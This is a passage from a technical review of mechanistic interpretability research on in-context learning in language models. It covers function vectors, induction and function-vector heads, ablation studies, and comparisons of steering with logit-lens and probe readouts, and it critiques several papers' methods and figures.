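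Yang and colleagues also tested how later layers use the vector. They passed it through the OV circuits of all the later heads and inserted the sum of the results in place of the original vector. This restored much of the gain in accuracy. Switching off the 10% of later heads that mattered most did far more damage than switching off a random 10%. So attention heads bring the task to the last token, and later heads account for much of its effect on the answer.

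As with the trained directions in the name circuit, a trained vector's success doesn't show that the model produces such a vector when it reads examples. Training can also encode in the vector which words count as answers. With a vector trained on judging whether one statement follows from another, the model scored 46% on a second task with the same true-or-false labels, but 1.3% or less on the other five tasks.

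In models that take images as well as text, training can make function vectors much more accurate. In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) extracted function vectors for relations such as "above" and "left of" from Qwen3-VL, then fine-tuned them on 1,000 examples. On new images with objects absent from training, the original vectors gave 23.3% accuracy and the fine-tuned ones 72.2%, while prompting with examples gave 21.3%. The fine-tuned vectors captured something general about the relations, but little of it came from the model's own activity during prompting.

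Yanaka and Yamamoto found that function vectors for negation worked best in middle layers and task vectors in late ones. They point out that adding a function vector leaves earlier results in place, while replacing the residual stream with a task vector overwrites them. A simpler explanation may be that the late-layer task vectors carry over an answer instead of a task. The negating word in their data was always "not", "no" or "n't". By the late layers, a saved stream may already contain an answer from its own prompt, and with so few possible answers, that answer would often be right for the new sentence too.

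### Adding and subtracting tasks

If a function vector represents a task, it might be possible to combine tasks by adding their vectors. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for copying the first item (Italy), copying the last item (France) and giving the capital of the first item (Rome). They then calculated a vector for giving the capital of the last item (Paris):

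last-capital = last-copy + first-capital − first-copy

Ideally, subtracting the first-copy vector from the first-capital vector leaves only "give the capital", and adding the last-copy vector contributes "use the last item". The researchers repeated this for eight tasks in GPT-J and compared each result with a function vector extracted directly from examples of the combined task. The scores count all queries, including those the model gets wrong when given ten examples.

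| Task for the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Calculated vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Company that makes a product | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| French translation | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The calculated vector was more accurate than the extracted vector on seven of the eight tasks, but it beat ordinary prompting on only three. It was almost twice as accurate as ordinary prompting for capital cities, even though the model had seen no examples of the combined task, but it almost always failed for antonyms.

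Todd and colleagues suggest that the successes depend on the model using different mechanisms to select a word and to transform it. That would explain why combining the two can work, but not why it works for capitals and fails for antonyms. GPT-J can produce antonyms for single words from a function vector, so the failure isn't simply due to an inability to produce antonyms.

Yang and colleagues added together two of their trained vectors, one for translating English into French and one for turning masculine nouns into feminine ones. The sum did substantially better than ordinary prompting on pairs such as "actor" and "actrice".

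Fu and colleagues let the model determine the proportions. They showed it one pair of objects in an image, such as a cup above and to the left of a shoe, and inserted each of four basic vectors (above, below, left of, right of) in turn. The more probable a vector made the correct second object, the more weight it got:

weight of *v* = P(second object, with *v* added) ÷ sum of this probability over all four vectors

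They then applied the weighted sum to a new image. On diagonal relations, for which they had no separate vectors, Qwen3-VL reached 45.1% accuracy, compared with 28.7% for ordinary prompting with four examples. OpenFlamingo, an older model, reached 16.8%, compared with 8.1%. Combining vectors helped both models, but both still got most of the questions wrong.

### What each example contributes

A function vector is an average over many prompts, so it doesn't show how the examples in a single prompt combine. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectured that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples before it. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea for function vectors, mainly in Gemma 2 2B.

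They defined a function vector for each prompt by adding up the outputs of the task-carrying heads at its last token. To isolate the contribution of example *i*, they blocked the last token from attending to any other example and extracted a vector *vᵢ*. They then looked for weights that made the sum match the vector from the whole prompt:

*v* ≈ *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *wₙvₙ*

The weights depend only on an example's place in the prompt, and the researchers used the same weights for a whole batch of prompts. The weighted sums closely matched the vectors, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, and accounted for at least 87.5% of the variation in them.

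Some of this agreement is built into attention, because a head's output is already a weighted sum over positions. Vectors from different examples of the same task are also likely to be similar, in which case many weighted sums would point in roughly the right direction. The study tested against chance to address such concerns, but its intervention is more persuasive. Inserting the reconstructed vectors into prompts without examples recovered most of the original vectors' effect on accuracy.

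Some examples contribute more than others. On ordinary tasks, the heads attended more to later examples, whatever they contained. The researchers therefore built prompts in which two-thirds of the examples were ambiguous, and found that the heads attended more to the unambiguous ones. If the task is to put words in capitals, for example, "USA → USA" is ambiguous because it fits both capitalising and copying, while "cat → CAT" fits only capitalising.

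Two mechanisms contribute to this preference. The first relies on each example's own key. When the researchers stopped the examples from attending to one another, the heads still preferred the unambiguous ones. The preference disappeared when the researchers replaced the ambiguous examples' keys with keys from unambiguous examples in other prompts. The second relies on comparing examples. When the examples could attend to earlier ones, the heads concentrated even more on the unambiguous examples.

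Letting examples attend to earlier ones could improve the function vector by changing where the heads attend or what information they collect there. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues combined the queries and keys from a run in which the examples could attend to one another with the values from a run in which they couldn't, and then did the reverse. The queries and keys contributed more consistently than the values, particularly with ambiguous prompts. So the comparison between examples mainly improves how the heads weight each example.

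### One concept in several formats

The tests with new layouts and ordinary sentences suggested that function vectors represent tasks abstractly. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested this with larger changes of format, using four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They presented seven concepts, including antonyms, synonyms and cause and effect, in three formats each (English word pairs, word pairs in another language, and English multiple-choice questions).

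Function vectors for the same concept were almost perpendicular when one came from word pairs and the other from multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, the vectors grouped mainly by format rather than by concept.

The researchers then searched for heads that represent a concept in the same way whatever the format. They compared each head's outputs for every pair among 1,050 prompts, using cosine similarity. A head scored highly if its outputs were more similar for prompts with the same concept, regardless of format:

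concept score of *h* = rank correlation between the similarity of two outputs and whether the prompts share a concept (1 if so, 0 if not)

The paper calls the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector. It also ranks the heads by Todd and colleagues' patching method and counts how many are near the top of both rankings.

| Model | In both top 5s | In both top 20s | In both top 100s |
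|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

Most of the heads with the strongest effect on behaviour are therefore not among those that represent the concept most consistently, although both kinds are in similar layers. The two lists of 100 heads share 28, compared with about 10 expected by chance among the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B.

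Patching within a single format might favour heads tied to that format, so the researchers took head outputs from word-pair prompts and inserted them into multiple-choice prompts. The same function-vector heads had the largest effects, and the concept heads still didn't stand out.

To see what each vector does, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended in a query such as "salty". Without an added vector, the model gave the first token of the French translation a probability of 49%, compared with 2% for "sweet". The researchers then added antonym vectors extracted from different formats.

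| Format the antonym vector came from | Token the function vector raised most | Token the concept vector raised most |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49 points) |
| French word pairs | "su", the start of a French word (+31 points) | "sweet" (+54 points) |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53 points) | "sweet" (+35 points) |

The function vector from multiple-choice questions made the model start a multiple-choice answer, and the one from French word pairs pushed it towards French. The concept vectors favoured the English antonym every time, but they generally had weaker effects than function vectors from a matching format and did very little in prompts without examples. Concept vectors may be able to strengthen a task that the prompt already suggests but not start one.

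This is consistent with the earlier transfer tests. Todd and colleagues changed the labels and punctuation around English word pairs and also tested ordinary sentences, but the right answer was still an English word. Opiełka and colleagues changed the language or form of the answer. A more accurate description of the antonym function vector is "answer with the opposite, in the way the examples did".

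### Choosing heads without patching

Ranking GPT-J's 448 attention heads by patching takes about 200,000 forward passes when using 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) proposes a method that requires only one.

They first measure how much attention each head usually pays from one token to another across a large collection of text. These averages predict what the head would write in a given context if it behaved as usual, and the difference shows what is specific to that context:

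deviation = what the head writes − what its average behaviour predicts

A head that attends from "K" to "Israel" in much the same way in every text should have a small deviation there, even if it writes a large vector, but a head that attends to "cold" and "short" only because they are answers in a list of opposites has a large deviation. Adler and colleagues select the heads with the largest deviations on a task and build the vector from those deviations instead of the heads' full outputs. They report that these vectors transfer to new prompts about as well as vectors from heads chosen by patching.

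A large deviation shows only that a head is behaving unusually, and the ranking also selects heads that track position or content. The causal evidence comes from inserting the finished vector, which tests the selected heads as a group.

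## Do copying heads or task-carrying heads drive in-context learning?

Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways. Few-shot accuracy is how often a model answers correctly when the prompt shows a task through a few examples. The other measure compares predictions early and late in ordinary text. A model's loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so better predictions have a lower loss, and

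token-loss difference = average loss on the 50th token − average loss on the 500th token

The larger the difference, the more the model gains from the extra text.

A component can matter a lot for the token-loss difference and hardly at all for accuracy on few-shot prompts, or the reverse. Suppose a head copies names from earlier in a document, raising the probability of a repeated token from 0.2 to 0.8 and lowering the loss on it by about 1.39. If 30% of the tokens near position 500 are such repeats, and almost none near position 50 are, the head adds about 0.42 to the token-loss difference. But it can't help a model continue "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:" with "slow", because "slow" isn't in the prompt. Another head might carry the information that the task is to give opposites and raise the probability of "slow" from 0.05 to 0.6, which could turn a wrong answer into a right one. But if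 only one token in a thousand in ordinary text depends on a list of examples, that head lowers the average loss by just 0.0025.

### The case for induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used the token-loss difference (with the sign reversed). They proposed that induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it, might account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. They studied 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and called their evidence preliminary and indirect. It has six parts:

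| Evidence | Models | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together in training | All sizes | Correlational |
| A changed architecture shifts both | One and two layers | Causal, but changes the whole model |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Up to six layers | Causal |
| Some induction heads also match by meaning | 13 billion parameters | Selected examples |
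| The known mechanism should improve late predictions | Mainly two layers, no feed-forward layers | Analysis of weights |
| Small and large models look alike on these measurements | All sizes | Extrapolation |

In every model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference jumped early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4. Induction heads formed in the same short period, and the models' predictions changed as one would expect if those heads were responsible. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at predicting the last token of "Dursleys", a word the text had already used, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter". Both earlier uses of "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

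The two changes could still have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model may first learn to combine layers at this point, which would make induction heads, and perhaps other mechanisms, possible. The timing is also less precise for the larger models, because the researchers had only about 15 snapshots of each.

To go beyond correlation, they changed how heads compute their keys, so that an induction head no longer needed an earlier layer to supply the previous token. Each head learned a number *s* between 0 and 1 and mixed neighbouring keys:

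new key at *j* = *s* × (key at *j*) + (1 − *s*) × (key at *j* − 1)

One-layer models with this change showed the jump that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that very small models need access to the previous token for the jump, but it doesn't rule out other mechanisms in larger models.

The ablations are the strongest evidence. In small models without feed-forward layers, almost all of the token-loss difference seemed to come from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues are less sure about small models with feed-forward layers, where some in-context learning could come from interactions between those layers and the heads. They had no ablations for their full-scale models.

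Some induction heads in large models appear to do more than copy. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model attended from a sentence in one language to the matching place in its translation. Another worked on a made-up list that labelled pairs of words by category, with 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, and so on. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type. Both heads also passed the test of attending to the right place in repeated random tokens, but the translation head scored only 0.20 for copying, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied text literally.

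These examples make it plausible that induction heads help with tasks, but the researchers didn't remove the heads to test this. The labelled list is also a fairly easy case for a copying head, because the right label is already in the prompt.

The token-loss difference is also a poor guide to few-shot ability, because it barely changes with model size, while larger models are generally much better at few-shot tasks. After the jump, the difference was roughly the same in a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. The larger models predicted tokens better at every position, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, well before the comparison begins.

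### Removing each kind of head

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a task from the examples to the point where the model answers. They used 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters (seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B).

Each model processed 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens. A head's induction score was its average attention from a repeated token to the token that had followed its first occurrence. The head's function-vector score came from Todd and colleagues' patching method.

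The top 2% of heads by induction score were mostly different from the top 2% by function-vector score. Seven models had no overlap, and the others had between 5% and 15%. But in most models, the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads, and the typical induction head ranked similarly high on function-vector score. Removing the top induction heads could therefore also remove some of the model's ability to carry tasks.

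To deal with this, Yin and Steinhardt left the top 2% of function-vector heads in place when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In Pythia 6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, this protects about 20. They removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads at a time, replacing each removed head's output with its average. To avoid testing on the tasks they had used to choose the heads, they scored function-vector heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, with ten examples in each prompt.

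Removing function-vector heads clearly reduced few-shot accuracy, even when the top induction heads were left in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads and removing induction heads had similar effects in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters, and the gap between them grew with model size.

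The token-loss difference gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced it more than removing task-carrying heads did, though the gap narrowed as models got larger. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head didn't have much more effect than removing random ones. Yin and Steinhardt therefore largely agree with Olsson and colleagues about how induction heads affect the token-loss difference, but they show that this finding doesn't carry over to few-shot tasks.

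The comparison between function-vector heads and induction heads is somewhat uneven. Function-vector heads were chosen for their effect on answers to few-shot prompts, so it's not very surprising that removing them harms answers to other few-shot prompts. Induction heads were chosen for where they attend, which is less direct evidence of any effect. A more balanced test would also rank heads by their effect on copying.

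It also matters whether heads with both roles are protected from removal. When they weren't, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) found the same in models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters when it removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such effects to the shared heads' ability to carry tasks. That is plausible, but these heads might also need to match earlier tokens to find the examples. Ablations that protect the shared heads can't settle this because they leave those heads in place.

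*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divided candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models into "writers" and "cancellers". Removing the writers had the opposite effect on the answer from removing the cancellers. If this holds more widely, removing both groups together could understate how much the writers contribute.

### The same test on newer models

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the protected ablations on three models, each trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was an ordinary model with 36 layers and about 3 billion parameters. The second began with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly copying some of its own layers, which then trained separately. The third passed its input through one block of eight layers twice.

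In all three models, as before, removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot performance more, while removing induction heads harmed the token-loss difference more. The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did on both measures. The importance of induction heads therefore depends partly on how the model is built, as well as on its size. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads that formed before the first round of copying.

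Kapl and colleagues also measured how much removing 9% of the heads raised the loss at each position in a text of 4,096 tokens. Beyond the first few tokens, the increase from removing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while the increase from removing induction heads kept growing. In the grown and looped models, removing induction heads eventually raised the loss more than removing function-vector heads did. In the ordinary model, removing function-vector heads still raised it more, even for late tokens.

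This is compatible with the apparently conflicting result for the token-loss difference, where induction heads mattered more in the ordinary model as well, because that measure subtracts the loss at a late position from the loss at an early one. Suppose that removing function-vector heads adds 0.30 to the loss at both position 50 and position 500. The increases cancel, and the difference stays the same. If removing induction heads adds 0.05 at position 50 and 0.15 at position 500, the difference falls by 0.10, even though predictions at both positions are better than without the function-vector heads. A large effect on the token-loss difference therefore shows that a head becomes more useful as the text gets longer, but not that it is the most useful head for predicting late tokens.

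### From copying to carrying tasks

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the two kinds of head through training, using eight checkpoints from each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as strong function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. By contrast, the heads that ended up as top induction heads had low function-vector scores throughout.

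One proposed explanation is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. The model learns the simpler induction mechanism first, and some heads later replace it with one that works better for tasks. This fits the evidence that induction heads appear first and that some of them turn into function-vector heads, while the reverse doesn't happen. However, some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so the early stage can't be necessary for every head.

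The second explanation is that these heads combine induction with something else. Their induction scores would then fall because they divide their attention among several tasks, while still performing induction. Yin and Steinhardt think their ablations count against this, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurt performance a lot. But they spared only the top 2% of induction heads, so the heads they removed could still have had higher induction scores than most heads in the model, and may not have been as specialised as the argument requires. The data don't clearly rule out either explanation.

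Few-shot accuracy began to improve around the time induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads appeared. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads produce the first improvement and function-vector heads produce the later ones.

To test whether models need the early stage, researchers have to interfere with training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same data. For one model, they ignored the loss on any token that completed a pair of tokens seen earlier in the same text, so the model gained nothing from learning to copy it. This removed 31.7% of the training signal. They tested both models on 34 tasks whose answers normally require more than copying, such as naming a country's capital.

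| Measure | Ordinary training | Copying discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at continuing repeated random tokens, at step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads that ever had an induction score above 80% | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Average few-shot accuracy | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Few-shot accuracy when no example has the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The second model was poor at copying, yet it learned the tasks about as well and at about the same point in training. The researchers also trained a third model, ignoring the same number of tokens but choosing them at random, and it scored 93.5% on repeated random tokens. So the second model copied poorly because of which tokens the researchers ignored, not how many.

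The last row helps explain the puzzle about few-shot accuracy. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples, where a model can copy it. When Şahin and colleagues excluded prompts whose examples contained the answer, the ordinary model's accuracy fell by about a quarter, while the model discouraged from copying became slightly more accurate. Some of the early improvement that Yin and Steinhardt saw could therefore have come from copying, although they used a different set of tasks.

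Function-vector heads still developed in the model discouraged from copying, and they still mattered for its answers. This makes it doubtful that strong induction heads must come first. A weaker version of the first explanation is still possible, in which ordinary training turns induction heads into function-vector heads only because they are already there. The experiment also left one strong induction head and several weaker ones, so it doesn't show that a model could manage without any matching.

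Some of that matching may come from the random starting weights. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer containing previous-token heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained model. The highest induction score among later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the highest-scoring heads were also among the strongest at the end of training. The effect is small, but it means an early induction score doesn't always show that a head has learned to copy.

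The same study also gives reason to doubt the token-loss difference as a measure of in-context learning. Over training, the model discouraged from copying got worse on this measure, while its few-shot accuracy kept pace with the ordinary model's. When the researchers counted only positions that copying couldn't predict, the two models no longer differed significantly on the measure. The sudden jump that Olsson and colleagues found was therefore probably a jump in copying. However, the few-shot accuracies are low in absolute terms, and the main results come from one pair of runs, with similar trends in two further runs and in models with 2.8 billion parameters.

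### Copying words instead of tokens

The studies so far treat copying as a token-by-token process. A model can't translate "waxwing" this way, because the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing" have no counterparts in the translation. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy the whole word's meaning, which they call concept induction heads. They tested for these heads in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters.

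Their test looks for a head that provides information about a token before it is due. They built prompts in which random tokens and then a name appeared, followed by the same random tokens again. Next, they replaced the first half with other random tokens, which left nothing to copy. They restored one head's output at the position just before the name was due to start again, and calculated

concept-copying score = P(second token of the name, with the head's output restored) − P(second token of the name, without it)

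A head that copies token by token would not be expected to raise the probability of the second token at this point. A comparison score measured how much each head raised the probability of the next token when the text contained only random tokens and no name. Few heads ranked near the top on both scores. The two kinds of head also attended to different tokens. If the next word was "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token-copying heads attended to "window" and concept-copying heads to "ane", where the whole word's meaning is usually available to the model.

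The researchers then removed each kind of head from Llama 2 7B. They gave the model a list of ten words and the start of a matching list, which repeated the words or gave their translations, synonyms or antonyms.

| Second list | Token-copying heads removed | Concept-copying heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| The same random tokens | Accuracy collapses | Little change |
| The same English words | Little change | Little change |
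| Translations, synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Accuracy falls |

A model can copy English words by either route, so removing only one kind of head makes little difference. When the researchers removed 32 token-copying heads and asked the model to repeat a long sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead. For example, it changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and moved some phrases around. The results were similar in Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, but less clear in Pythia 6.9B, one of the models Yin and Steinhardt used.

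To translate a word correctly, a model needs both concept-copying heads, which supply the word's meaning, and function-vector heads, which supply the target language. Feucht and colleagues recorded the outputs of 80 concept-copying heads as Llama 2 7B translated a word from Spanish to Italian, then inserted them as it translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model often gave the Chinese translation of the Spanish word. When they moved the outputs of function-vector heads from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one, the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian.

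In both Llama models, however, the head with the highest concept-copying score also had the highest function-vector score. When Yin and Steinhardt removed function-vector heads from Llama 2 7B, some of the damage may therefore have come from the loss of concept copying. Protecting induction heads wouldn't have prevented this, because they identified those heads with random tokens, which have no meaning to copy. The two scores are only weakly correlated across all heads, so the overlap probably affects a few heads at most.

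### Which disagreements are about definitions?

The most obvious disagreement about words is over "in-context learning". Olsson and colleagues knew that most researchers used the term for few-shot tasks, but they chose the token-loss difference because it didn't depend on a choice of tasks. Apart from a few examples, they didn't measure performance on few-shot tasks, so a reader who takes their claim to be about those tasks will wrongly think that Yin and Steinhardt refuted it.

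The definition of "induction head" is just as unsettled. Olsson and colleagues require a head to attend to the right place and to raise the score of the token there, while Yin and Steinhardt's score measures only attention. This difference matters because two of the ten heads with the highest attention scores in Şahin and colleagues' ordinary model lowered the right token's score. A broader definition that counts matching by meaning as induction would also include concept-copying heads. Feucht and colleagues mention another group that calls function-vector heads "symbolic induction heads". Under that definition, Yin and Steinhardt would be comparing two kinds of induction head.

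Models with 1 to 7 billion parameters can mostly still do few-shot tasks after losing the heads that copy single tokens, provided that their strongest function-vector heads remain. Şahin and colleagues' results suggest that strong copying needn't develop before a model can do few-shot tasks. Nobody in these studies removed heads from a model with more than 8 billion parameters, or from one trained to follow instructions, so it is still unclear how far the results apply to the models that most people use.

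## When does a reading in words miss what a component does?

Function vectors are a good test of readings in words because researchers already know what the vectors do. If adding a vector makes GPT-J answer with opposites, the vector must carry enough information to start that task, whatever its projection onto the vocabulary looks like. Todd and colleagues projected the vectors for six tasks and then tried to rebuild each vector from its projection.

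### Rebuilding a function vector from its words

For several tasks, the top words are plausible answers. The plural vector's list begins with "cards", "stocks" and "helmets", and the past-tense vector's list begins with "received", "changed" and "killed". The list for capital cities includes "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". The antonym vector's list includes words such as "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate", which suggest reversal but would rarely be the right answer. The list for English-to-French translation is mostly word fragments and stray characters, so a reader could not guess the task from it.

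To find out how much of a task these words capture, the researchers turned each projection into a probability for every token and kept only the top 100 tokens. They then searched for a new vector whose projection matched those probabilities as closely as possible. They repeated the search with all roughly 50,000 tokens and tested both rebuilt vectors on prompts without examples.

| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
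|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalising words | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Capital cities | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tenses | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

GPT-J averages 5.5% on these tasks with no vector, so for antonyms, capitalisation and French, a vector that matches the top 100 words is about as good as no vector. The capital-city and plural vectors keep more of their effect. This may be because they partly work by raising the scores of all capitals or all plurals, while the rest of the model's computation determines which one is right.

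Matching every token restores most of the effect for antonyms and nearly all of it for French. The projection of the French vector therefore contains the information that the model uses, but this information is spread across the exact scores of thousands of tokens, too many for a person to read. A list of the top ten or even the top 100 words leaves it out.

The test with 100 tokens may exaggerate the loss. Its target gives no probability to any other token, whereas the original vector does, so the search may produce a vector unlike anything the model normally uses. For capital cities, matching all the tokens made the vector worse than matching 100. Accuracy on that task varied a lot between runs (standard deviations of 18.5 and 15.1 points), and Todd and colleagues don't explain the drop. The final normalisation may contribute, since it removes a vector's length. Two vectors that point the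 same way have the same projection, but the longer one changes the residual stream more when a researcher adds it.

### Steering without a readable answer

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, compared readings and interventions on a larger scale. This single-author preprint covers 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, namely the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral. Its function vectors come from the whole residual stream instead of selected heads:

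*v* = average stream at the last token with five examples − average stream at the last token without examples

For each task, Nadaf wrote eight prompts with different wordings, such as "The capital of France is" and "capital(France) =". To steer the model, Nadaf added the vector to the stream at the last token, tried many layers and strengths, and kept the best result. For most tasks, an answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens.

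Nadaf also applied the logit lens to the prompts without examples. The lens succeeded on a prompt if the first token of the right answer was among its ten highest-scoring tokens, and Nadaf again kept the best layer. Both steering and the lens needed an accuracy above 10% to count as working for a task in a given model, which gave these totals for the 72 combinations:

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
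|---|---|---|
| Logit lens works | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens fails | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf expected to find answers that the lens could read but steering couldn't produce. More often, steering produced answers that the lens couldn't read, so Nadaf concludes that function vectors work through parts of the residual stream that the unembedding matrix doesn't read.

The contrast between 10 and 3 is uncertain because it depends on how accuracy is scored across the eight wordings. By the preprint's definition, steering works if its average accuracy over those wordings is above 10%, but the published totals match the accuracy on the best wording. For example, steering base Llama to name a thing's category, such as "bird" for "robin", worked 8.5% of the time on average and 40% with the best wording. Applying the definition to the published averages without changing the lens scores gives 9 cases where only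 steering works and 8 where only the lens works. The lens scores also seem to come from the best wording, so averaging them could change the totals further.

Three of those eight cases involve reversing the sentiment of a phrase. For this task, Nadaf scored the lens by whether the stream leaned towards positive or negative words. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so a 10% threshold is far too low. Without the sentiment task, the totals are 9 and 5, which still favours steering, but not by much. The preprint's claim that steering does at least as well as the lens for every task on every model can't be right, because the lens must have the higher score in the three cases where only the lens works.

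The sentiment task also seems to explain why the preprint counts 10 cases of steering without a readable answer in one place and 14 in another. If the lens has to produce the first token of the right phrase instead of the right sentiment, it fails on this task in four more models where steering works. The number of combinations where both methods work then falls from 58 to 54, which matches the second set of totals. The preprint doesn't give this explanation.

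### Two stronger decoders

The logit lens could fail because the middle layers store the answer in a different form. Nadaf therefore tried a basic version of the tuned lens, which corrects the stream at each layer before applying the unembedding matrix. This version rescales and shifts each coordinate to make the result resemble the final stream. It recovered only one of the 14 cases, first letters in the instruction-tuned Llama, where the score rose from 4.7% to 12.8%. On average, the correction made answers slightly harder to read in five of the six models.

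Nadaf also trained a small neural network, called a probe, to name the answer from the stream, and tested it on words it hadn't been trained on. Nadaf trained a control probe of the same design on answers shuffled among the words, so it could learn which answers were common but not which one belonged to a new word. The main probe had to score at least 10% and beat the control by at least 5 points, which it did in five of the ten original cases, marked here with an asterisk.

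| Task and model | Steering, best wording | Logit lens | Probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city, base Llama* | 88% | 5.6% | 39.6% | 12.5% |
| Category, base Llama* | 40% | 2.3% | 44.1% | 18.4% |
| First letter, base Llama | 46% | 0.0% | 33.1% | 30.9% |
| Object colour, base Llama | 48% | 2.4% | 82.4% | 88.2% |
| First letter, tuned Llama* | 96% | 4.7% | 49.3% | 30.9% |
| First letter, tuned Gemma* | 100% | 8.1% | 91.2% | 34.6% |
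| Object colour, tuned Gemma | 90% | 5.9% | 88.2% | 93.4% |
| Capital city, tuned Mistral* | 54% | 5.6% | 11.8% | 0.7% |
| Object colour, tuned Mistral | 88% | 7.1% | 88.2% | 98.5% |
| Synonym, tuned Mistral | 44% | 9.1% | 4.9% | 4.2% |

Without the control, Nadaf would have reported that the probe could read object colours in every model, even though it may only have learned which colours are common.

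But the preprint overstates its result when it describes the other five cases as invisible to every decoder. Three of them use the object-colour task, which has about eight possible answers. The probe gets ten guesses, so even the control is nearly always right. In the tuned Mistral model, the control scored 98.5%, so even a perfect probe could not have beaten it by 5 points.

The probe can also miss information that is present. It scored 0% on past tenses in base Mistral, where the ordinary logit lens scored 100%. Most verbs have their own past form, so a probe tested on new verbs has to output words that were never answers during its training.

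For first letters, Nadaf's scoring of steering was too lenient. An answer counted as correct if the right letter appeared anywhere in the first three generated tokens, apparently in upper or lower case, so a vector that only made the model repeat the word would get a perfect score.

### What happens in the steered runs

A more basic problem with the comparison is that Nadaf applied all three decoders to runs without the added vector, in which base Llama named the right capital only about 8% of the time. A lens score of 5.6% in those runs is not surprising, and it doesn't show whether the answer becomes readable once the vector is added.

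Nadaf tested that separately by applying the logit lens to steered runs. In the tuned Mistral model, adding the vector raised the lens's score for object colours from 1.2% to 91.8%. The answer was therefore readable in the runs where steering worked, even though this is one of the ten cases of steering without a readable answer. In all six models, tasks with higher steered accuracy also tended to have larger rises in the lens's score.

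In base Llama, however, the lens never scored above 7.8% for capitals in steered runs, at any later layer or with any wording. Nadaf concludes that the vector changes the answer in a way the lens does not detect, perhaps by redirecting attention. But at the last layer, the lens matches the model's output. If the steered model's next token began the right capital 88% of the time, the lens would have to rank that token first just as often there.

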